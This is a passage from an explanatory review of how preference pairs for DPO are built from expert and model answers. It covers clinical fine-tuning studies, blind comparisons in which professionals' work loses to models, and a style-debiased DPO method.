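The bottom row most closely matches a dataset in which an expert writes each answer from scratch and that answer is preferred because the expert wrote it. Training on those pairs made the model worse under both losses, yet SFT on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers improved it by 2.45 and 5.05 points. The answers were useful to imitate, so the harm came from contrasting them with the model's own text.

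CLAIR did best of all with APO-zero, but with DPO it did no better than ranking two of the model's own answers. Likelihood displacement would explain this if near-identical pairs tend to cause it and APO-zero prevents it, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Their results are also optimistic because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the benchmark itself. Averaged over the checkpoints, CLAIR gained 2.93 points with APO-zero on the June version and lost 1.68 with DPO.

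The revisions were not especially small, averaging 1,108 character edits from their drafts, compared with 1,607 for fresh answers. Revised answers were also less probable than the drafts both before and after training, the same pattern Wang and colleagues found in self-play.

When an expert revises a model's draft, the revision captures knowledge the model lacks only where the draft raises a relevant point. A pharmacist correcting the ibuprofen answer would certainly change the sentence about safety, but she might not add a question about kidney disease, which the draft never mentions, because people tend to stay close to the draft they are editing. A model revising the draft is limited by its own knowledge. If GPT-4 Turbo shared the base model's mistake about warfarin, it would improve the wording of the wrong advice, and training on the pair would teach the base model to prefer the reworded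 version.

### Preferring the model's answer in a tie

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a tie-breaking rule meant to limit the mismatch between the model and its training data without rewriting answers. Liquid AI began with about a million conversations from existing datasets. For each one, it sampled five answers from its model after SFT and added them to the one or two answers already in the data. A jury of language models scored all the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, with ties going to the model's own answers. For instruction-following prompts, CLAIR then refined the chosen answer. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained. Liquid AI reports no experiment that isolates the tie rule.

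The rule does no harm when tied answers are equally good, but a tie may only mean that the jury can't see the difference. This is most likely where the expert knows something that language models don't. If no juror knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, the pharmacist's answer and a fluent wrong one may get the same score, in which case the wrong one becomes the chosen answer. A jury that preferred longer answers could rank the pharmacist's last and make it the rejected one. Even without ties, a single expert answer among six equally good ones would come first only one time in six.

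Liquid AI's SFT stage is a partial safeguard. Before preference training, the model learns to imitate chosen answers from the outside preference data, which make up 8.2% of the SFT examples for most of the company's models. The model could therefore learn from an expert's answer in that data even if the answer lost every later comparison.

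## Clinical tasks: four definitions of the preferred answer

Medical teams can often build preference pairs from answer keys they already have. Savage, Ma and colleagues did this for four tasks in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), and trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on each task. The preferred answer came from a different source in each task.

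| Task | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection | Diagnosis from a physician | The diagnosis not selected | 300 |
| Triage a patient's message | One physician's decision | The alternative | 1,300 |
| Answer an exam question | The exam key | A random wrong option | 4,095 |
| Summarise a discharge note | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4,500 |

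For the infection task, GPT-4 wrote 400 cases of patients with white blood cells in the urine but no symptoms, and 400 of patients who also had urinary symptoms. Three physicians then checked the cases and made them more varied. The prompts to GPT-4 therefore set the intended diagnosis before any physician read the case.

One physician on the team graded 2,400 triage messages from Stanford clinics by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The team then removed messages that were ambiguous or needed no response, which left 1,800. The test set therefore lacks the messages that are hardest to triage. The team used that physician's labels for both training and testing, so a high score means that a model reproduces one person's decisions.

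The exam questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The team kept those on diagnosis and treatment and removed the answer options, so the model had to write its own answer. The team still took the rejected answers from those options. No physician took part in making the summary pairs, and GPT-4 also graded the results.

### Results

For classification and triage, Savage and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a model sends 30 messages to a physician and 24 of them belong there, its precision is 0.8. If 40 messages belonged there in all, its recall, also called sensitivity, is 0.6. F1 is their harmonic mean:

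$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In this example, F1 is 0.69. The score depends on which label is treated as positive, and it doesn't count correct uses of the other label.

| | Llama 3, base | SFT | DPO | Mistral, base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, F1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Who should reply, F1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
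| Urgency, F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Exam questions, correct | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries, rated 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.52 for Mistral's SFT score on who should reply, while the results section gives 0.58. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because SFT only raised the share of physician messages that Mistral caught from 20% to 25%, and the results section reports a p-value above .99 for the change.

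The exam questions provide the best evidence for DPO. At least two physicians graded every answer, and DPO raised Llama 3's score by 8 points and Mistral's by 7, or roughly 30 of the 410 test questions each. Both gains were significant. The gain from SFT is harder to interpret because part of it may have come from learning to commit to one short answer. SFT narrowed Llama 3's gap with Mistral from 15 points to 5.

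DPO raised summary scores by 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the test, a model could raise its score by writing more like GPT-4, even if physicians would not find its summaries more useful.

### Where the triage gains came from

An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), includes the sensitivities and specificities behind the triage scores. Sensitivity is the share of physician messages, or of urgent messages, that the model flagged. Specificity is the share of the remaining messages that it did not flag.

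| | Physician messages: sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent messages: sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 30% | 99% | 89% | 70% |
| Llama 3, SFT | 34% | 99% | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3, DPO | 80% | 84% | 63% | 90% |
| Mistral, base | 20% | 94% | 63% | 85% |
| Mistral, SFT | 25% | 95% | 64% | 83% |
| Mistral, DPO | 64% | 89% | 76% | 78% |

Llama 3 got its best urgency F1, 0.91, after DPO, but that version missed 37% of urgent messages, compared with 24% for the SFT model and 11% for the base model. A model that finds 63% of urgent messages can't have an F1 above 0.77 for that label, even if every message it flags is urgent, so the published scores must use *nonurgent* as the positive label. If they do, and about one message in six was urgent, the sensitivities and specificities reproduce all six published urgency scores. Mistral's F1 fell slightly after DPO, although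 the model caught more urgent messages. A clinic worried about missed emergencies would reverse the ranking of results for both models.

DPO improved the models' decisions about who should reply, but a change of threshold may explain much of the improvement. After SFT, Llama 3 sent two thirds of the physician messages to a medical assistant. DPO made it much more likely to choose a physician, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, shows how well a model can tell two groups apart, separately from how readily it chooses one of them. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of two overlapping bell curves that represent the model's evidence for each group. Llama 3's d′ was about 1.9 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO, so the model had become no better at telling the messages apart. Mistral's rose from about 1.0 to 1.6, which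 a change of threshold can't explain.

For urgency, Llama 3's d′ was about 1.8 before fine-tuning, 1.2 after SFT and 1.6 after DPO. DPO recovered most of what SFT had lost but did not exceed the base model's score. Adjusting the cutoff on the SFT model's label probabilities would have taken little computing time and shown how much of DPO's gain over SFT remained. DPO needed two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

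### Do negative examples teach deeper comprehension?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, while rejected answers let DPO teach a model to recognise more complex patterns. Their evidence is that DPO added nothing on the infection task but usually helped on the harder tasks. But SFT had already brought both models to 0.97 or higher on the infection task, so no method could have added much there.

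The 2024 version had a fifth task that the journal article leaves out. The models had to choose among three causes of low blood sodium using three laboratory values, in cases that were otherwise worded identically. Neither method worked: Llama 3 scored 0.18 before and after SFT and 0.27 after DPO, not a significant gain, and Mistral ended at 0.16. This doesn't refute the explanation, because small models often handle numbers badly, but word association was useless here and the rejected answers didn't provide anything better.

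In a task with two labels, the rejected answer also contains no new information, because anyone who knows the right label knows the wrong one. Let g be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. If the model always gives one of the two labels, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g - g_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

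Both losses fall as g rises, so SFT already makes the wrong label less likely. The methods differ in how they weight the examples. When a model gives the right label with 95% probability, the SFT loss is only 0.05 and the example has little further influence. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 for every message, even those the model already gets right, so its first steps weight them all equally. DPO can therefore change a model after SFT has levelled off without teaching it anything about what makes a message urgent. Consistent with this, Feng and Yang (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* that DPO alone could match competitive SFT accuracy in a model the size of GPT-2 when the pairs closely paralleled the supervised task.

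The exam questions are different because the answer key doesn't determine which wrong option goes into the pair. Randomly chosen wrong options take no extra work to produce, are known from the key to be wrong, and usually resemble the right answer in length and form, so the model can't rely much on style to tell them apart. But the model may never have been inclined to give them. Suppose the right answer is a kidney infection and the model usually answers bladder infection, but the random draw selects appendicitis. The pair then does little to correct the model's actual mistake. The SFT models still answered about 70% of the test questions wrongly, so their own mistakes could have supplied many rejected answers. The paper doesn't compare the two sources.

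Another control would be to take the wrong options from other questions. In Cai and colleagues' programming tests, most of the benefit remained after a similar swap. If the same happened here, it would be very unlikely that the benefit came from the model learning why one diagnosis fits a patient better than another.

### Whether more SFT would have done the same

DPO began from the best SFT model, so the DPO models had also received more training. The team ran SFT until the validation error levelled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have helped. But error on reference answers can level off while accuracy keeps changing, and the paper reports no model that received extra SFT instead of DPO. The team also tried more settings for DPO, testing three values of β as well as four learning rates.

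Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, did include matched SFT. They used 10,000 instructions for each of two models that answer questions about medical images. SFT raised accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0% in the first model and from 49.1% to 51.9% in the second. With nine versions of DPO, accuracy ranged from 39.0% to 42.0% in the first model and from 49.6% to 53.2% in the second. They concluded that DPO's benefits may come largely from additional training.

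A complex clinical task doesn't guarantee a gain either. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to diagnose infertility and plan treatment. They also ran SFT to a plateau before DPO. Average accuracy on three structured decisions was 76.7% after SFT and 76.0% after DPO, but the share of written diagnoses with at least one correct diagnosis fell from 87% to 41%. A second pass over the preference data cut accuracy in choosing the treatment strategy from 75% to 12%.

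Some results support learning from contrast. DPO's advantage over SFT in *Olmo 3* persisted through later reinforcement learning. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model in the same family, and its benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the preference mattered, although the effect was small. Savage and colleagues could have run the same test on the summary task by reversing the labels on the GPT-4 and Llama 2 summaries.

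### Rejecting only reports that score badly

A reference answer is sometimes no better than the model's, so Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, filtered their pairs by the quality of the model's answer. Their 8-billion-parameter model expands the short findings a physician calls out during a scan into a full report. After SFT, the model wrote a report for every cue in a synthetic dataset of about 21,500. A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, compared each report with the cue and the physician's original report. If the judge scored the model's report below 3 out of 5 for accuracy or completeness, the original became the chosen answer and the model's report the rejected one. This produced 1,804 pairs, about 8% of the number they would have had by always preferring the physician's report.

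They wanted to catch errors such as misreading a cue that mentions an enlarged gallbladder, gallstones and then "size 8.6 x 4.6". A physician knows that these numbers describe the gallbladder, but the model might attach them to the stones. The model can learn something clinical from a pair containing that mistake. If the model had got it right, the two reports might differ only in phrasing, and DPO would make a correct report less likely because a physician hadn't written it.

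Such pairs would have been common without the filter, because the SFT model already averaged 4.62 out of 5 for accuracy on the test set, and specialists judged most of the finished model's reports at least as good as the originals. The SFT model was also trained on synthetic reports, while the chosen answers in the pairs were physicians' originals, so every unfiltered pair could have taught the model to distinguish the two sources. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, included 300 cases that their SFT model had answered correctly, to keep the data balanced. They don't test whether those cases contributed to the damage from DPO.

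DPO raised UltraReporter's accuracy from 4.62 to 4.82 and its completeness from 4.78 to 4.82, as graded by GPT-4.1. Hao and colleagues did not train on unfiltered pairs, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the filter. They did vary the threshold for selecting synthetic SFT data; raising it from 1 to 3 made little difference, and stricter values made results worse. They also did not run SFT on the 1,804 original reports, which might have helped by itself.

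The filter also checks only the model's report in each pair. If the physician's report contains an error, a judge that uses it as the reference may penalise a correct report from the model. Cues average 31 Chinese characters and reports 283, so the physician's report may contain findings that are not in the cue. The model's report could then score low on completeness because it left out findings it had no basis to include, and training on the pair would encourage the model to invent them.

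A report with a serious fault also differs from the original in many harmless ways. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) argues that plain DPO misses the clinical differences between reports because findings are mixed with irrelevant wording. Kim and colleagues avoided most irrelevant differences in wording by having GPT-4o change one detail of a correct answer, such as "right" to "left", while keeping its length and tone. DPO on 10,000 such pairs reached 45.5% on the image questions, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions. However, the researchers selected examples that mention such details and report no SFT run on the same examples, so the choice of examples may account for some of the gain.

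## Professionals whose answers lose to the model's

In several recent blind comparisons, professionals have preferred a model's work to their colleagues' most of the time. If a dataset builder had labelled the expert's answer as the better one in every pair, training would have pushed the model away from the answers the judges usually preferred. That labelling rule was easier to defend in 2022, when evaluators usually preferred human-written summaries to GPT-3's.

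### What a wrong label costs

Suppose 100 pairs each contain an expert's answer and a base model's, and competent judges would prefer the expert's in 70 of them. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the expert's answers should score ln(70/30), or 0.85, above the model's. The gap should be 0 if the judges would prefer the expert's answer in 50 pairs, and −0.85 if they would prefer it in 30. A dataset that always labels the expert's answer as preferred records 100 wins for the expert in all three cases.

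Let p be the share of labels that favour the expert, and let g be the DPO margin multiplied by β. The average loss is −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g). Training therefore pushes g upward in proportion to p − σ(g), and the push stops when σ(g) equals p. Training starts at g = 0, where σ(g) is 0.5.

| Judges prefer the expert, out of 100 | Correct gap | First push, judged labels | First push, labels by authorship |
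|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 70 | 0.85 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 30 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.50 |

Labelling by authorship sets p to 1, so the push never reaches zero, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how large g gets. If training raised g to 3 in the 70-win case, the model would give the expert's answer a 95% chance of being preferred. Its loss against the judges' actual preferences would be 0.95, compared with 0.69 for an untrained model and 0.61 for a model with the correct gap.

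Huang and Goyal's fixed labels were close to the 70-win case. Llama-3.2-1B got worse when trained on them but improved when trained on judged labels for the same texts.

An overall win rate also doesn't show which prompts the expert loses. If the expert's win rate is 70%, then 70% of judges might prefer the expert's answer on every prompt, or all of them might prefer the expert's answer on 70 prompts out of 100 and the model's on the other 30. In the second case, the builder could keep the 70 good labels and reverse the rest, but only after someone had compared the answers.

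### Physicians' answers

Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, took patients' questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where moderators check the credentials of doctors who reply. They started from 300 recent, highly rated physician replies, kept 86 that were clear and generally applicable, and drew 20 at random. They pasted the questions for those 20 replies, unedited, into GPT-4.0 and Meta AI. Between March and May 2025, 52 physicians from several regions each saw three of the questions and ranked the three unlabelled answers to each.

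The physicians' replies ranked last, with a mean rank of 2.53, behind Meta AI at 1.83 and GPT-4.0 at 1.63. GPT-4.0 ranked above the physician in 118 of 150 rankings, and the mean ranks imply that Meta AI did so about 74% of the time. The physicians' Bradley–Terry score would be about 1.3 below GPT-4.0's, since ln(32/118) ≈ −1.3, so always labeling the physician's answer as preferred would contradict most of the rankings.

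The result is limited evidence about commissioned expert answers. The doctors on Reddit were replying to strangers, often in a conversational tone, and nobody had asked them for an exemplary answer. More than half of the judges had practised for under five years, and surgery was the most common specialty, so many were probably judging outside their own field. They ranked answers by which "most appropriately answers the question", without scoring accuracy separately. They knew from the invitation that the study compared physicians with AI, and a forum post is easy to recognise. The 150 rankings cover only 20 questions, so they provide less information than 150 independent rankings would.

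In a test described in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians' across the criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The panel also found that the physicians' answers more often missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context or ignored local healthcare arrangements. OpenAI was testing its own product on qualities that it uses physicians' feedback to improve. However, better layout can't explain the difference in missed warning signs, which are faults of substance.

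Another of OpenAI's tests, HealthBench, scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote. The original version used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to 5,000 realistic medical scenarios. Both GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors could still improve the answers of older models from September 2024, so it may be right to label a doctor's edit of a draft "chosen" even when an answer the doctor wrote from scratch shouldn't be.

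Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected answers for HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench, from physicians in the relevant specialty, who again had unlimited time and web access. In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make models fail, which should favour the human answers. Tokenfeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs* reports that the physicians scored 43.7 and the best system, a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians, scored 59.0. By September 2026, the top score reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was 63.4.

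GPT-5.4 is also the grader, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI measured scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scores are adjusted for length, so the models didn't win just by writing more.

### Work from other professions

Short answers to patients might suit language models unusually well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested longer work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product, which had taken them about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and model versions of 220 tasks, and typically spent more than an hour on each comparison. Each model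 produced three versions per task, and three people judged each version.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. The professionals' work was strictly better in the other 52.4%. Automatically labeling the professional's answer as preferred would have been wrong when the model won and arbitrary when the two tied. GPT-5 came second with 38.8%, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, and GPT-4o came last of the seven models.

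That changed within months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with professionals, and GPT-5.4 83.0%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, so the professionals' answers won only 15.1% of comparisons. OpenAI has since dropped the comparison with professionals from its announcements. Its July 2026 post on GPT-5.6 rates models against one another, and its September post on GPT-6 Astra gives no GDPval score. GPT-5.5's result is therefore the latest available, and newer models have probably widened the lead.

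Like a prompt in a preference dataset, each GDPval task includes all the necessary context and requires a single response. GDPval therefore leaves out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. Professionals may still do better than the model at such work, but dataset builders would struggle to turn much of it into a prompt with two answers.

### Scoring human and model answers together

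To avoid assuming whose answer is better, a dataset builder can pool the human's answer with several models' answers and score them all. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics tutoring in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. For each point in a dialogue, they collected the human tutor's next turn and one each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. One model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each of these turns. GPT-4o rated each turn out of 10 for teaching quality, using criteria such as whether it identified the mistake and gave a hint without revealing the answer.

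The final score was λy + (1 − λ)r, where y is the predicted chance of a correct reply, r is the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight on y, normally 0.5. Two turns became a preference pair only if their scores differed by more than 0.1.

In one dialogue from the paper, a student calculates the profit on some strawberries but forgets what they cost to buy. The human tutor mentions the cost and tells the student to try again. The tutor's turn gets a 33% chance of a correct reply from the student and a rating of 4. GPT-4o's turn works out the cost and profit for half a dozen strawberries, then asks the student to redo the total. It gets a 59% chance and a rating of 10. If we divide each rating by 10 and average it with the chance of a correct reply, the scores are about 0.37 for the tutor and 0.80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's turn would therefore be the chosen answer in a training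 pair, whereas labeling by authorship would have rejected it.

| Source of the turns | Predicted correct replies | Accurate turns | Teaching quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 45% | 99% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 99% | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 43% | 82% | 7.20 |
| Llama after SFT on human turns | 47% | 86% | 4.73 |
| Llama after DPO on the scored pairs | 65% | 97% | 9.37 |

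On average, GPT-4o was slightly better than the human tutors at eliciting correct replies, but in many cases the human turn did better. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to the human tutors' brevity. Pooling human and model turns keeps the better human turns, which a rule that always preferred the strongest model would discard.

The ranking in the table also depends on the criterion. The human tutors clearly beat the untrained Llama on accuracy but scored slightly lower on overall teaching quality, though Llama's prompt contained the grading criteria. SFT on the human turns then lowered Llama's teaching score to 4.73. If the human answers are weak by the standard that matters, using them as SFT data instead of in preference pairs won't solve the problem.

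The tutors, however, were crowd workers rather than expert teachers, and GPT-3.5 played the students. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it wrote its turns with the grading criteria in its prompt and then did the grading. Two student volunteers who compared 50 sets of turns gave it a smaller lead over the human tutors on teaching quality, 8.07 to 7.36. They rated the two almost equally on how likely the student was to answer correctly.

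Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, left out human answers. Real counselling sessions are private, and the quality of therapists' responses varies with their training and experience, so the team worked with specialists in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles to use as the standard instead of therapists' responses. Four cover empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three cover whether a response helps clients explore their thoughts, supports their autonomy and suits their readiness to change.

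For each of 26,483 client messages, the team sampled answers from four of 20 language models. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle the specialists had defined. Pairs of answers whose average ratings differed by at least one point went into the dataset, PsyCoPref. It has about 36,000 pairs, none of which includes an answer written by a therapist.

Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs. One agreed with the recorded preference on 184 and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174. This supports the labels well, although the one-point rule had already removed the closest pairs. The check can't show how a skilled therapist's answer would have ranked, because the pool contained no such answers.

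In one of the paper's examples, a client fears that relatives plan to kill them and that strangers have poisoned a water fountain, and suspects something more than anxiety. Zhang and colleagues prefer their trained model's answer to GPT-4o's because it shows more empathy and invites the client to explore the fears in more detail. Neither answer suggests a psychiatric assessment, which a clinician might consider the most important thing to say. None of the seven principles directly covers whether a response recognises that a client may need medical care, so an expert who wrote a brief, urgent referral could lose to a warmer answer that didn't include one.

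### Fluent answers and correct ones

Defenders of labels by authorship can also object to the other comparisons on the grounds that judges who prefer the model may be rewarding presentation. Brooks and colleagues accept that their models' answers were better organised and formatted than the forum replies. The Decoder (2025) points out that models can gain on GDPval from neat formatting even when their content is no better, and more than 80% of the deliverables were PDFs, spreadsheets or other formatted files. On plain text, Claude Opus 4.1 still trailed the professionals by a wide margin. Blinding was also imperfect, since graders might have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes, and Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

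Judges who can't check the content, or don't take the time to, can prefer a fluent wrong answer to the pharmacist's warning about ibuprofen. In that case, labeling the pharmacist's answer as preferred because of who wrote it would be correct.

Presentation doesn't always favour the model, though. Formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost on GDPval. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and prompting it to check its work removed them and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The graders also had over an hour per comparison and had to justify each choice in writing, so they were less likely to judge on looks alone.

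The objection is a good reason to choose judges who can check facts and to have them score correctness separately from style, but not to assume that the expert's answer is better. When both answers are correct, labeling the expert's as preferred because of who wrote it can also teach style (see the next section).

### When authorship is a safe label

Most of the models that beat professionals in these tests were frontier systems. The base model in an expert-data project is often much smaller, so their win rates are a poor guide to how it would do. A small model in a specialised field may still lose nearly every comparison. In the clinical experiments above, Llama 3 8B answered only 7% of the exam questions correctly before fine-tuning, so the answer key would have beaten it on at least 93% of them. Even strong models differ widely. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), almost 800 Elo points separate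 the best and worst models on a version of GDPval. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, and on the usual scale that gap means the better model wins about 99% of the time.

A label that is correct at the start of training can also become wrong as the model improves. Before training on PsyCoPref, Llama 3 8B beat GPT-4o in 18.5% of comparisons when both wrote answers of similar length, with GPT-4o as the judge. After several rounds of DPO on its own newly scored answers, it won 77.0%. If Zhang and colleagues had always marked GPT-4o's answer as chosen, about four in five labels would have been right at the beginning and fewer than one in four at the end. The same problem can occur in SPIN, because its chosen answers never change.

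Authorship is a safe label when the expert would win nearly every comparison with the current model on the dataset's prompts and the judges can tell whether an answer is correct. A builder can estimate the expert's win rate with a small blind trial. If independent specialists prefer the expert's answer in 95 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%, and few labels will be wrong. If they prefer it in only 70, Huang and Goyal's results suggest that labels from judges would be much better than labels based on authorship. It is unclear how far above 70% the rate must be for authorship to be a safe label.

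When experts' answers beat the model's too rarely overall, a builder can still use them on prompts where the model has clearly failed, as the Islamic-ethics and ultrasound teams did. Beating a known failure is much easier than beating every answer the model gives. The expert's answer still needs checking, since the physicians in OpenAI's test missed warning signs even with unlimited time.

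## Rejected answers that are correct: style mixed with substance

Labelling answers by author can mislead even when the expert's answer is at least as good as the model's, if both are correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara encountered this problem while teaching models the contents of a set of documents. They first continued a model's pretraining on text synthesised from the documents to store the facts, then used DPO to help the model recall them. Each DPO pair preferred a gold answer to the model's own sample. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote the gold answers rather than experts, but a dataset that always prefers the expert's answer has the same structure.

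### How DPO suppresses a correct answer

One test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, which the model had to answer from memory. A training question asks how a character who is the last man on Earth responds to the Chrysler Building. The gold answer gives brief reasoning and picks option C, in 76 words. The model's answer also picks C, in 116 words, but is labeled as rejected.

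DPO's loss doesn't distinguish a fact from the phrasing around it, so it lowers the probability of the whole rejected text, including a correct fact stated in the model's own words. Raising the gold answer's probability makes the right option more likely, but only in the gold answer's wording. Every pair also has the same weight at the start of training, so the two thirds of pairs that differ only in style dominate the first steps.

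Length made the style difference very easy to learn. On multiple-choice questions, the gold answers averaged 61 words and the model's averaged 135, and the model's answer was longer in 98.1% of pairs. On free-text questions, the averages were 73 and 254 words, and the model's answer was longer in 99.5% of pairs. A model could therefore reduce its loss on nearly every pair by learning to write less, without learning anything about the stories.

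### Reversing the style-only pairs

Yamamoto and Kawahara's method, style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO), starts with a judge model that scores how far each rejected answer agrees with the gold answer on the facts, from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 means a factual difference, and the pair keeps its label. The other pairs count as style-only, and the method reverses them, so that training favours the model's answer over the gold one. If Δ is the DPO margin and p is the share of pairs with a factual difference, the loss for one pair is

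$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) & \text{if the facts differ} \\ -w\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) & \text{if only the style differs} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The paper illustrates the weight with five pairs, two factual and three style-only, so p is 0.4 and w is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Suppose every pair pushes the model one unit towards the gold answers' style, and each factual pair also pushes it one unit towards the right facts.

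| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Push on style | Push on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (ordinary DPO) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse them with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Dropping the style-only pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the factual pairs differ in style too. Reversing the style-only pairs and weighting each by p/(1 − p) cancels the style preference from the factual pairs for any p. With N pairs, the factual group contributes Np units of style preference in one direction, and the reversed group contributes N(1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = Np units in the other.

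### What the cancellation assumes

The proof assumes that the margin is the sum of a factual part and a style part, and that the style part is the same in every pair. If the style difference in the three style-only pairs were 1.5 times as large, the total would be 2 − 3 × 2/3 × 1.5 = −1, and training would push the model towards its own style. The proof also covers only the average push at the very start of training.

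The assumption is plausible when one model writes all the gold answers to a template and another writes all the rejected ones. On QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, rejected answers averaged 146 words in the factual group and 134 in the style-only group, so the groups were not simply split by length. The assumption would fit expert answers less well, because a pharmacist might write two lines where she agrees with the model and a long paragraph where she has to correct it, and a single weight couldn't cancel both differences.

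The method also depends on the judge. When the judge was given only the question and the two answers, it found factual differences in about 11% of the multiple-choice pairs. When it was also given the story, it found them in about 33%, which gives the figure of two thirds correct. The judge with the story could catch errors in details that the gold answer leaves out. But its instructions also included checking whether the answer used the story's key terms, and a further factor lowered the scores of answers that copied less wording from the story. Some of the "factual" differences may therefore be differences in wording, which the method is meant to remove.

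If a judge labels a pair style-only when the rejected answer lacks a needed warning about bleeding, reversing the pair trains the model to prefer the answer without the warning. The first judge's instructions were to ignore differences in level of detail, which makes this kind of mistake more likely in medicine than in questions about a person or a date.

Reversal also had the side effect of lowering the probability of the gold answers in most pairs, including the token that ends each answer. In early runs, the model could no longer stop writing. Yamamoto and Kawahara left the ending token out of the margin and added a penalty for making a correct rejected answer less likely than it was before training.

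### Results on stories

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 QuALITY articles, then on 52,582 pairs. The table shows accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions and the average length of the final model's answers.

| Preference training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Final answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.2% | 28 words |
| DPO, learning rate from the original DPO paper | 52.8% | 47.0% | 223 words |
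| DPO, half that rate | 56.0% | 54.6% | 15 words |
| SamPO, a length-corrected DPO | 57.3% | 57.3% | 2 words |
| SD-DPO, main run | 59.2% | 58.0% | 382 words |
| SD-DPO, average of three runs | 58.6% | 56.8% | not reported |

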